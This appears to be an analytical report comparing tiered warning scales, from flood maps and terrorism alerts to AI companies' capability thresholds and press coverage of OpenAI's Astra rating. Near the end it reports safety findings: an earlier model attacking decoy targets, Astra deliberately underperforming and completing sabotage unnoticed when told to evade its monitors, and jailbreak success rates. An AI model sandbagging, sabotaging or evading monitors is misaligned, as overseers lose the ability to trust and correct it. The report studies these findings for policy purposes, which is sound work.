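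But the figures don't show that the line caused people to build there. Rivers wind, so a lot of land lies close to a floodplain. The nearest band has about 37% more developed land than the next one out, mostly because it is bigger. The shares of land developed in the two bands are nearly the same, at 15% and 14%. Americans also built towns beside rivers and harbours long before FEMA drew any maps.

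Development in the nearest band outside the line grew by 18%, in the middle of the range for all the outside bands. One would expect it to have grown fastest if the line were attracting development. The slower growth inside is consistent with the rules discouraging building there, but these totals show no sign that the lost building moved to just outside the line. The team's simulation of growth up to 2060 doesn't support the argument either, since it has developed land growing by 18% inside the line and only 7% to 8% outside.

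*The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets* (Ostriker and Russo, 2022) provides a better test of cause and effect. Ostriker and Russo digitised some of Florida's first flood maps, from the 1970s and 1980s, and compared land just inside the original 1% line with land just outside it. The maps were crude and landowners had little influence over them, so land on the two sides should have been similar at first, and older land-use records supported this. Today, there is 9% less development just inside the old line than just outside it.

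So the line does affect where people build. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from building that moved across the line and how much from building that never happened. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the line brought insurance costs and a rule that new houses must stand above the expected flood level. This rule raised the share of new houses built at a safe height by 27 percentage points. Ostriker and Russo found that buyers would not pay extra for the added safety, so builders were probably responding to the regulation rather than to demand from buyers.

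They also estimated what the single line costs society. By their model, the rules cut expected flood damage by 60%, with three-quarters of that coming from raising houses and a quarter from building in safer places. But after accounting for costs to builders and residents, the policy achieved at most about a tenth of the possible benefit. It was too strict on the safer land inside the line and too lenient on the most dangerous land. A charge that varied with each home's risk would do much better, gaining more than $2,700 per new house. This is a strong case for a graded rule, but it carries over to public warnings only if people would respond to the grades without being charged for them.

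### Five colours, two in regular use

The US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System in 2002, after the attacks of September 2001. Its five levels were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The colours were meant to reflect both the probability of an attack and how serious it might be, according to the Columbus, Georgia Office of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System*. Putting two quantities on one scale creates the problem that Cox described in risk matrices. The definitions didn't help much, since orange meant a "high risk" of terrorist attacks and red a "severe risk".

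In practice, the national level moved little on the five-level scale. It was always yellow or orange, apart from a red alert in 2006 for flights from Britain, and never dropped to blue or green. In November 2010, the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) page listed the country at yellow and the airlines at orange.

In 2009 the department asked a 17-member task force to review the system. Its members wrote that there was at best indifference to the system and at worst "a disturbing lack of public confidence" (quoted in Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*). They disagreed about whether to keep the colours, but recommended cutting the five levels to three and making "guarded" the normal level, so that the country would not always be on heightened alert.

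The task force also found that the system had no staff of its own to manage it in a crisis. The proposed reforms listed by Security Debrief included criteria for deciding when to issue an alert, a procedure for applying them to new information, and a way to give the public the supporting facts. Without published criteria, outsiders could not check whether a change from yellow to orange was justified. People had complained that officials were using the alerts as a political tool, according to *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009), a university library's summary of the review.

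A change of colour triggered set actions by federal agencies and by state and local governments, and affected security at some airports. Local officials still complained that the information was too vague and left police scrambling to work out what to do, OODA Loop reported. Many members of the public who commented on the system during the review associated it only with airports, according to BanderasNews (2009), perhaps because they heard the announcements there.

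The colours made very little difference to ordinary people. The department published a one-page guide for citizens, but a family could hardly live differently in an orange month than in a yellow one. Schneier (2009), a security writer, argued in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* that an alert is ineffective if it creates vague dread and gives people nothing to do about it. He added that keeping people afraid is one of terrorists' aims.

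The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colour-coded levels in April 2011. It began with two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that was also specific and about to happen, and had no permanent level. Each alert was to describe the threat, recommend what people should do and expire on a stated date. The department then issued no alerts for more than four years, because no threat met the standard. In December 2015 it added a "bulletin" for general trends that didn't justify an alert, which gave a scheme designed to be simpler a third tier below the original two.

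The reform does not show whether two levels work better than five, because it also removed the colours, the permanent warning and the vague wording, and nobody measured how the public behaved before and after. A five-level system with clear criteria and an expiry date might have done better than the old one, and people would surely have lost interest just as much in a two-level system stuck on "elevated" for years.

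### More words for storms

The Storm Prediction Center, by contrast, added the categories Marginal and Enhanced to its thunderstorm outlooks in October 2014. Marginal replaced "See Text", a category that referred readers to the written forecast.

The Center had used the word Slight for a wide range of days, some of them dangerous. It added levels so that really bad storms on a "slight risk" day would not surprise people, according to CBS News' *Forecasters add new levels of storm outlooks* (2014). CBS News noted that the Center used to write its outlooks for local forecasters and broadcasters, who could explain them, but the internet had let anyone read them. The National Weather Service also wanted to describe the likelihood of severe weather better and make its short-range and medium-range forecasts more consistent.

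The Center proposed the categories in response to feedback from partners, and published examples for comment before adopting them. After the comment period, it concluded that the public wanted clearer terms, according to CBS News' *New, Expanded Weather Risk Categories*. But people who respond to a Weather Service consultation are unlikely to be typical of the public, and a later survey by Ernst and colleagues found that most people couldn't put the five words in order.

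Forecasters already estimated the probability of tornadoes, hail and damaging wind, and used a table to convert the probabilities into categories. Marginal, for example, starts at a 2% chance of a tornado near a given point. The Center created the new categories by adding thresholds to this scale, not by improving its forecasts. In Blackwell's terms, the new categories gave a perfect reader more information.

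The change gave the public no new instructions. MemphisWeather.blog (2014) told its readers that watches and warnings, the messages that tell people to get ready or take shelter, would stay the same. An outlook comes earlier, when a school might sensibly move a football match or a family might check that its weather radio works. The labels Slight and Enhanced don't specify which of these to do. The levels are more useful to emergency managers, who plan around them, than to most households.

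The survey by Ernst and colleagues evaluated the scale's wording. The scale was changed so that fewer storms would catch people by surprise, and the survey can't show whether that happened. A study would have to compare what people did before and after the change on the kind of day that the old scale called Slight and the new one calls Enhanced. It could count cancelled events, for instance, or check how many people knew that storms were coming.

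### An alert with advice attached

Smog alerts use a single threshold and have no legal force. Neidell (2009), in *Information, Avoidance Behavior, and Health*, studied southern California, where officials issued an alert if they expected ozone to reach 0.20 parts per million the next day. The alert advised people, especially children, older people and those with breathing problems, to cut down on outdoor activity. Air quality is nearly the same on days forecast at 0.19 and 0.20, so if people behave differently on those days, the alert is probably the reason.

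Neidell compared attendance at outdoor attractions, including the Los Angeles Zoo, on days just above and just below the alert threshold. Significantly fewer people came on alert days, even though the zoo stayed open and visitors faced no fines. The warning applied to that day and gave simple advice that was easy to follow, since most people could go another time.

In a related study, Graff Zivin and Neidell found that when officials issued alerts two days in a row, the response had largely disappeared by the second day. People can put off a trip once, but putting it off again is harder. If the response to specific advice fades within two days, years at yellow alert were unlikely to keep people vigilant.

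Neither the smog alert nor the flood map's 0.2% line requires households to do anything, but only the smog alert has produced a clear response. The main difference is that officials announced the alert and told people what to do. Shaded X, the zone that the 0.2% line marks, comes with neither a notice nor advice of its own. The colour-coded terrorism alerts were widely publicised but gave the public no useful advice. This fits the theory that an extra tier is worth having only if it calls for a different response.

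The New York maps are a partial exception, because prices fell even though the maps did not yet require anyone to act. A buyer choosing between two houses doesn't need instructions to offer less for the riskier one, and the maps came with a duty that people could already foresee. People can work out for themselves how to act on a label if they are already making a decision it is relevant to.

Other differences between the cases could also matter. The 1% line marks a greater hazard than the 0.2% line, and people are reminded of it more often. To test whether advice matters, lenders in randomly chosen counties could send buyers in shaded X a notice with the price of a policy for that house. If more of these buyers insured than those in the other counties, a middle tier could change behaviour without a legal duty. If not, the duty probably explains most of the insurance bought at the 1% line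 too.

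## How AI companies have redrawn their capability levels

The US government kept its five terrorism colours for nine years before replacing them, but AI companies redraw their scales far more often. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all changed how many levels they use or what the levels mean, and they have usually published their reasons. Because the companies wrote these explanations themselves, they are more likely to reveal the trouble staff had with a scale than any motive a company would rather hide. They still help show whether each change served the company's own decision-makers, regulators or the public.

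### Anthropic stops numbering its models

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy gave models a numbered AI Safety Level (ASL), and each level came with a set of safeguards. The number described both the model and its safeguards, so anyone could use it to rank models.

In October 2024 Anthropic kept its numbered levels for safeguards but stopped applying them to models. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company wanted to match safeguards to specific abilities instead of broad categories of model. Anthropic set separate capability thresholds for different dangers, so a model that was good at biology could get stronger safeguards for biology without being treated as equally dangerous in every other area.

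This made sense inside the company, but it made the number harder for the public to interpret. An ASL-3 label now means that a model has strong protection because it might be dangerous. It's as if FEMA labelled houses by the height of their stilts. A buyer couldn't tell whether a high number was good or bad news, because tall stilts protect a house but also suggest that the land floods.

The same revision removed the 2023 policy's sixfold safety buffer between the models Anthropic tested and the next threshold. The buffer was measured by how much further Anthropic could scale up a model before it became dangerous. In its notes on the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It was reasonable to drop a number that nobody could estimate reliably, but outsiders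 could have used it to see how close a model was to the threshold, which they can't learn from the phrase "below the threshold."

Anthropic also turned one threshold into a "checkpoint". In 2023, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have automatically needed stronger safeguards. From 2024, that ability only triggered more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the ability, as first defined, didn't justify the stronger safeguards. It had set the original threshold partly to have something in place while it worked out what the threats were.

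In March 2025 Anthropic added more thresholds to the policy, including one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also split its threshold for automating AI research into a lower one for doing the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for dramatically speeding up progress. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each ASL by the time it had built models at the level below. It wrote in the change log that keeping the promise would add needless complexity because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

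That is a good argument against ranking all dangers on a single scale, because nobody can say whether a model that does a junior researcher's work is a level above or below one that helps a novice make a pathogen. It is a much weaker argument against tiers within a single area. A model that can help experts invent a new weapon is plainly more dangerous than one that can only help novices copy an existing one, and Anthropic still distinguishes the two in its list of thresholds.

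### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Nine months later it rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. In the post introducing it, Anthropic (2026) judged that the thresholds had pushed its own staff to build better safeguards and encouraged other companies to adopt similar policies.

Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could show the evidence to governments and competitors and persuade them to act too. It says this mostly did not happen. Models clearly came close to the thresholds, but the company often couldn't tell whether they had crossed them, which left it with "a weak external case" for action by others.

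Anthropic uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for cases where testing can't settle whether a model's risk is low or high, and gives biology as an example. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. FEMA has less of this problem when it spends several years on a flood map, because rivers change slowly.

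A test for dangerous capabilities can stop being useful when most harmless models pass it too. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, every dangerous model passes the test, and half of the harmless ones do. A model that fails is harmless, and a model that passes has a 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%, chance of being dangerous. If models improve until 90% of the harmless ones pass, a pass raises the chance only from 20% to 22%. A fail would still show that a model is harmless, but almost every model would pass.

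OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has. OpenAI has therefore sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

A single threshold can therefore produce three groups of models: those clearly below it, those the company can't place, and those clearly above it. Both companies already give the middle group the stronger safeguards, but it has no official label, and the public hears about it only in phrases such as "cannot rule out". A named middle tier for uncertain cases would at least describe what the companies know. Readers would need to be told that this tier marks uncertainty, whereas shaded X on a flood map mostly marks a lower hazard.

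Anthropic partly blames the tests, but it also says that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had made little headway in US federal politics. Even a perfectly clear threshold might not have persuaded governments to act.

### A label that costs money to apply

A company may also have reasons not to announce that it has crossed a threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their assessment of the new policy, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI describe the company's reasoning that higher thresholds would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed them. This is the kind of bias that Crawford and Sobel analysed. When the same label warns the public and places a large burden on the issuer, that burden can make the warning less reliable.

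Version 3.0 weakened the link between a model's capability level and the safeguards Anthropic must have in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. For each threshold, the new version lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

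The new policy also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They give its overall view of the danger, including any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. Anthropic hopes the reports will make the public more aware of such gaps. This change, which replaces a label with an explanation, is one of the few in any of the three frameworks with an explicit public purpose.

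Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more positively, because they think an honest account of a company's limits is better than a promise it won't keep. They still have doubts that bear on public warnings. They argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending a release won't get the same reaction. They also say Anthropic is "grading its own homework", since it sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

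The point about the pause is persuasive. People can understand that a company has stopped work without knowing what ASL-4 means, just as visitors to the Los Angeles Zoo could follow a smog alert without understanding ozone. But a pause only works as a signal if the company is willing to stop, and Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would. The old policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

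### What is left of the ASLs

The company has since revised the policy four more times, and version 3.4, from July, was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). According to an appendix to that version, Anthropic still uses ASL numbers to describe its existing models' safeguards, but no longer uses them to plan for future models because it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid". For future levels of ability, Anthropic says a developer should instead make a strong argument that its systems are safe.

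An argument can cover details that a number leaves out, and an expert reviewer may well prefer it. But most people will never read a long technical argument, so the change serves experts and the company better than the public. The company concedes in its policy that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

Anthropic has also had trouble keeping the thresholds themselves fixed. It added one for automated AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, merged the two in February 2026, clarified the merged version in April and revised it again in July. In its change log, Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

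A company now meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also meets the threshold if the rate of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a year, which together make ninefold progress. At double that rate, a year would bring 9 × 9, or 81-fold, progress. A reader could easily take "doubling" to mean only eighteenfold.

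The July revision settled another case. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools bring it back up to ninefold. AI has then doubled what the rate of progress would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue. That rule is sensible for detecting runaway acceleration, but it means "threshold not met" can be true while AI is doing much of the work, which few people would guess from the phrase.

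The threshold doesn't necessarily describe a particular model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. According to a document dated the day before, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a model. They look contradictory to someone who thinks of a threshold as a line that models cross.

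Frequent revisions also make it hard to track the danger over time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has separate sections on two thresholds that had changed since the previous report. FEMA often moves the 1% line on its maps, but the line's definition has stayed the same for half a century, so if a house enters the zone, either the hazard or FEMA's knowledge of it has changed. When an AI model crosses a threshold that its developer revised a few months earlier, readers also have to check whether the revision explains the crossing.

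### OpenAI cuts four ratings to two thresholds

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk. In April 2025, OpenAI cut this to two thresholds, High and Critical. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model as High if its abilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", meaning they make familiar dangers much more likely. A model is Critical if its abilities pose a real risk of severe harm from "a qualitatively new threat vector", meaning a kind of danger without precedent.

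OpenAI removed "low" and "medium" because, according to the change log, they were "not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI praises the new thresholds because each leads to specific commitments. In line with the theory of tiers, OpenAI kept the two boundaries that changed its own actions.

"Medium" did have a public role, however. As Fortune (2025) noted, OpenAI had previously said that it would not release a model with more than a "medium risk". The boundary between medium and high therefore limited what OpenAI could release, and the new High threshold replaced it. OpenAI lost little by removing the boundary between low and medium, which had no effect on release under that policy. But a move from low to medium had given the public some notice that models were getting closer to High, and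 the new ratings don't distinguish among models below that threshold.

The meaning of the words changed too. The old release limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas High and Critical now describe what a model can do before safeguards are added. Comparing a "medium" model from 2024 with a "High" one from 2026 therefore means comparing a residual risk with an ability. Fortune reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it took appropriate steps to reduce the dangers. That was a fair account, but it can make a release sound more reckless than it is, because a High model with good safeguards may be less dangerous to the public than a weaker model without any.

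Anthropic and OpenAI have also changed which dangers they rate. OpenAI stopped using its framework for persuasion, which it now handles through its rules for users, and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research. Anthropic's version 3.0 also dropped nuclear and radiological threats, and Williams and Freund note that the company gave no reason. Readers can't tell from the ratings alone whether a company left out a danger because it thinks the danger is small, can't measure it, or deals with it elsewhere.

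### The same abilities with different consequences

The two companies are easiest to compare on biological and chemical weapons, because each has two thresholds there, and therefore three tiers.

| Threshold | Tier it opens | What the model can do | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: non-novel weapons | Middle | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keeps its ASL-3 protections or better |
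| OpenAI: High | Middle | Give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats | Adds security controls, and puts safeguards against misuse in place before release |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | Top | Stand in for the rare experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon | Extends protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advises policymakers on the most worrying threats |
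| OpenAI: Critical | Top | Help an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a threat without a human | Halts development until it has specified good enough safeguards |

Both companies put helping novices make known weapons in the middle tier and helping with new weapons in the top tier, but OpenAI's Critical threshold also covers a model that makes a known, regulated agent by itself.

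The actions differ much more. In the middle tier, both companies rely on safeguards that block misuse and protect the model from theft. In the top tier, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections, while OpenAI's framework calls for a halt until better ones exist. Anthropic does recommend that the industry meet a higher standard in that tier, with security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers. A reader who knew only that each company had a model in its top tier would know roughly what the models could do, but not what either company would do next.

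The consequences of reaching a level can also depend on competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its own. It must first confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. In flood zones, by contrast, a bank can't waive the insurance requirement even if a competing bank has stopped checking the flood map.

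### Google DeepMind adds an earlier line

Unlike OpenAI, which removed its lower levels, Google DeepMind added one. Its Frontier Safety Framework had used Critical Capability Levels as the main threshold in each area. In September 2025, the company sharpened the definitions of these levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance and safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1, effective 17 April 2026, introduced Tracked Capability Levels as an earlier threshold in some areas.

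The two changes complement each other. Reserving the main threshold for the gravest threats leaves a wider range of capability below it, where models have no label, and an earlier threshold divides that range. The word "tracked" suggests that models are watched more closely once they reach the earlier threshold, while the heaviest requirements still apply at the main one. Precautions don't begin at the earlier threshold, because Google DeepMind says it already applies safety and security measures before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level.

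Anthropic has considered a similar step. Its version 3.4 says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated AI research, which would trigger milder versions of the same safeguards. In the example with four groups of homes, a middle tier was worth having once households could choose a light measure as well as a heavy one. Companies have many light measures, such as extra tests, closer monitoring or limits on who can use a model, so they have good reason to want a middle tier for their own use.

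The case for an early threshold is weaker for the public. Such a threshold could show people that a danger is approaching, as OpenAI's old "medium" level did to some extent, but only if the company announces when a model reaches it and explains what will change. Otherwise few people will know the tier exists, just as few homeowners in the shaded X flood zone know they live there.

### Tiers written for regulators

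Regulators have pushed companies towards tiers more directly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the European Union's code of practice asks signatories to set clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk, and to explain how they use these to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The code also requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. This resembles Anthropic's promise to define the next level before a model could reach it, which the company dropped in March 2025.

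METR's (2025) template for company frameworks, based mainly on the code, includes a section for estimating when models will reach higher tiers. Such estimates could be very useful to the public, because a school or hospital could plan around a forecast that Tier 3 is a year away but can do little with the news that a model is in Tier 2.

OpenAI's governance framework, written to satisfy the law, has three numbered tiers for cyberattacks and three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. Tier 1 is for models that offer little more than public information or give experts minor help. OpenAI had removed its lower ratings because it didn't use them, but this framework describes the bottom of the scale again.

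The two OpenAI documents define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework defines it as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The governance framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Yet the governance framework's upper two tiers start at the same levels of ability as those in the Preparedness Framework, when one would expect them to start lower if the document is meant to catch much smaller disasters.

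OpenAI says the tiers for weapons quantify what a model can do, but the tier descriptions contain no probabilities or test scores. The tiers may still be measurable in the sense that OpenAI can design tests for them.

Anthropic also keeps a separate document for regulators, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which uses a tiered system to judge models. Anthropic published the framework shortly before California's law took effect in January 2026, and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary statement of best practice. A company can therefore give up numbered levels in one document and keep tiers in another. This gives regulators something to check and leaves the company free to revise its own policy, but the public has to work out which document a label comes from.

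A June 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued for going further, with tiers that are standard across companies and defined in numbers. Automated AI research shows why a common standard would help. Doubling the rate of progress can meet Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or improvements that arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months in a row. If AI tripled the rate of progress at both companies, Anthropic could announce it had crossed its threshold while OpenAI truthfully said it had not reached Critical. People would reasonably but wrongly conclude that Anthropic's models were more powerful.

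Numbers would be harder to agree on than wording. FEMA can estimate a 1% flood because it has decades of river records, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks. If a tier were defined as a certain yearly chance of a thousand deaths, people would argue about how anyone could know that chance instead of what "meaningful" means. Any honest estimate would probably be a range wide enough to cover more than one tier. Still, publishing the range would let people see how unsure a company was and compare its estimate with those of other companies. Companies can standardize their definitions before they agree on numbers. The table shows that two competitors have already come close to a common scale for biological weapons without being required to.

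### Levels left empty

The highest levels on these scales have drawn the most criticism, because companies named them without saying what they would do when a model reached them. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy reserved ASL-4 standards for more dangerous models but never clearly defined them. Anthropic says it left them undefined on purpose, since it couldn't know what safeguards such models would need. By 2026 it thought some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It decided against writing easier standards and calling them ASL-4, because it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

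*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, also criticized the High threshold for cyberattacks, the level below Critical, as vague and said it was very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide. The framework set no safeguard standard for Critical models. It required OpenAI to halt development until it had written one, and OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

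On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused the work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued under the stricter controls.

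These measures were substantial. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. But outsiders couldn't check whether the measures met the Critical standard, because OpenAI had never published one. Even without a published standard, the Critical level made the company stop and think, which is part of its purpose, but no one could learn from it in advance what a Critical rating would lead to.

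On 18 August OpenAI also promised to revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way and that most of the existing document dated from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Its *Path to Astra*, which confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 announcement. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release, rather than by capability level.

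Astra also creates a problem for the regulators' scale. Tier 3 for cyberattacks has the same definition as Critical, so a Critical model should also be in Tier 3, the highest tier. The European code asks for a tier that has not yet been reached, so OpenAI would seem to need either a fourth tier or a new definition of the third. If it only redefines the third, Astra could drop a tier without becoming less capable.

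## How AI risk ratings have been announced and reported

OpenAI announced Astra's rating in three statements over four weeks, each more definite than the last. Midway through that period, Anthropic changed one of its ratings by a single word. People who relied on the news for these events learned only the parts of each rating that journalists reported.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Critical means roughly that a model can break into many well-defended systems without a person guiding it. OpenAI had only a few days of preliminary test results and some expert opinion, and was still testing. It said it was speaking so early because it thought people should know about a possible shift in what its models could do.

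On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that "we now believe Astra meets" the threshold. By then OpenAI had much stronger evidence. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two more previously unknown flaws.

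Two days later OpenAI released Astra, which it called "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and the first headlines treated that doubt differently. SiliconANGLE kept it by using "may" in *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, led with the slowdown, which was certain, and explained the doubt below the headline. A day later, iClarified published *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026). OpenAI had not said that Astra hit the threshold, and iClarified's own summary used the company's phrase "cannot rule out". People who read only the headline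 were told that Astra had crossed the threshold when OpenAI was still checking.

These headlines are examples and not a sample, so they can't show how often editors dropped the doubt.

The "hits" headline proved right three and a half weeks later, but it was a poor guide in August. Campus Technology's headline from the week after the release, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, was accurate. It would have looked like old news to someone who had already read "hits", although OpenAI had gone from a suspicion to a working attack on a browser in the meantime.

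OpenAI's scale has no separate label for models that might have crossed a threshold, so it is easy to report them as if they had. If an editor cuts "cannot rule out" to save space, the remaining label is "Critical". Weather forecasters use the word "watch" when a tornado is only possible, and an editor shortening "tornado watch" would probably keep that word.

Constantin's article also gets the order of the levels wrong in one place. It correctly puts Critical at the top and High one level below, but later says that OpenAI had tightened its controls in June "as its models neared the top bar for biology". OpenAI describes what seems to be the same episode, dates it to June 2025, and says the models were approaching High, the lower threshold. This is the mistake one would expect if people hear "High" as the top of a scale, as most respondents did when Ernst and colleagues asked them to rank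 the thunderstorm levels. However, a single slip is weak evidence, especially from a writer who had just explained the scale.

### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, its highest level of dangerous capability, and then released it. Critical is a measure of capability. If it were a measure of risk, releasing Astra would be reckless, and some of the August coverage made it sound like one. SiliconANGLE wrote that OpenAI's framework ranks the "risks posed by an LLM", and Constantin's headline also used the word "risk".

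The Critical rating describes what Astra can do before safeguards, while the decision to release it depends on the risk that remains after them. OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both from attackers misusing Astra and from harmful actions the model takes by itself.

To reduce misuse, OpenAI limited the abilities available to most customers. According to Campus Technology, the public version will review and patch code but refuses to write working attacks, and OpenAI gave the stronger cyber abilities to a small group of testers first. OpenAI also tested Astra with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High.

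Astra was vulnerable to 8.5% of the jailbreaks and Sol to 41%, nearly five times as many. All else equal, a successful jailbreak of Astra would have to do nearly five times as much harm as one of Sol for Astra to be the riskier model to release.

The same figures can look much less reassuring when attackers try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk, so the true figure could be much lower, or higher for a skilled attacker. Outsiders cannot work out the residual risk from what OpenAI published.

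The evidence on harmful actions by the model itself is also mixed. OpenAI set up decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI reported in its safety overview that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed.

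The rating did not reflect that one protection had improved and another had weakened. Campus Technology explained all this clearly, but its headline was about the threshold. OpenAI rated Astra's ability with one memorable word but did not rate the remaining danger, which it described in several pages of technical prose.

### Anthropic rates what is left

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic sums up the residual risk in a word or two. In the first, from February 2026, it rated four dangers. The August ratings in the table are as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

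| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment: models acting against people's intentions in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (later corrected to low) | Low |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

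By August all four dangers had the same rating, apart from the added uncertainty in the last, so readers could no longer tell which one worried Anthropic most. The single-word rating also covers two risks that Anthropic says it considers: the extra risk from its own models, and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. These could be very different if competitors' models are just as capable.

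The "Critical" rating for OpenAI's model describes its ability before safeguards, while the "low" rating for Anthropic's describes the danger after them. The ratings therefore don't show that Anthropic's models are safer, though a reader who sees both might well conclude that. They also don't cover the same dangers. Anthropic's Risk Reports have no separate rating for cyberattacks, an omission that the blogger thezvi calls odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

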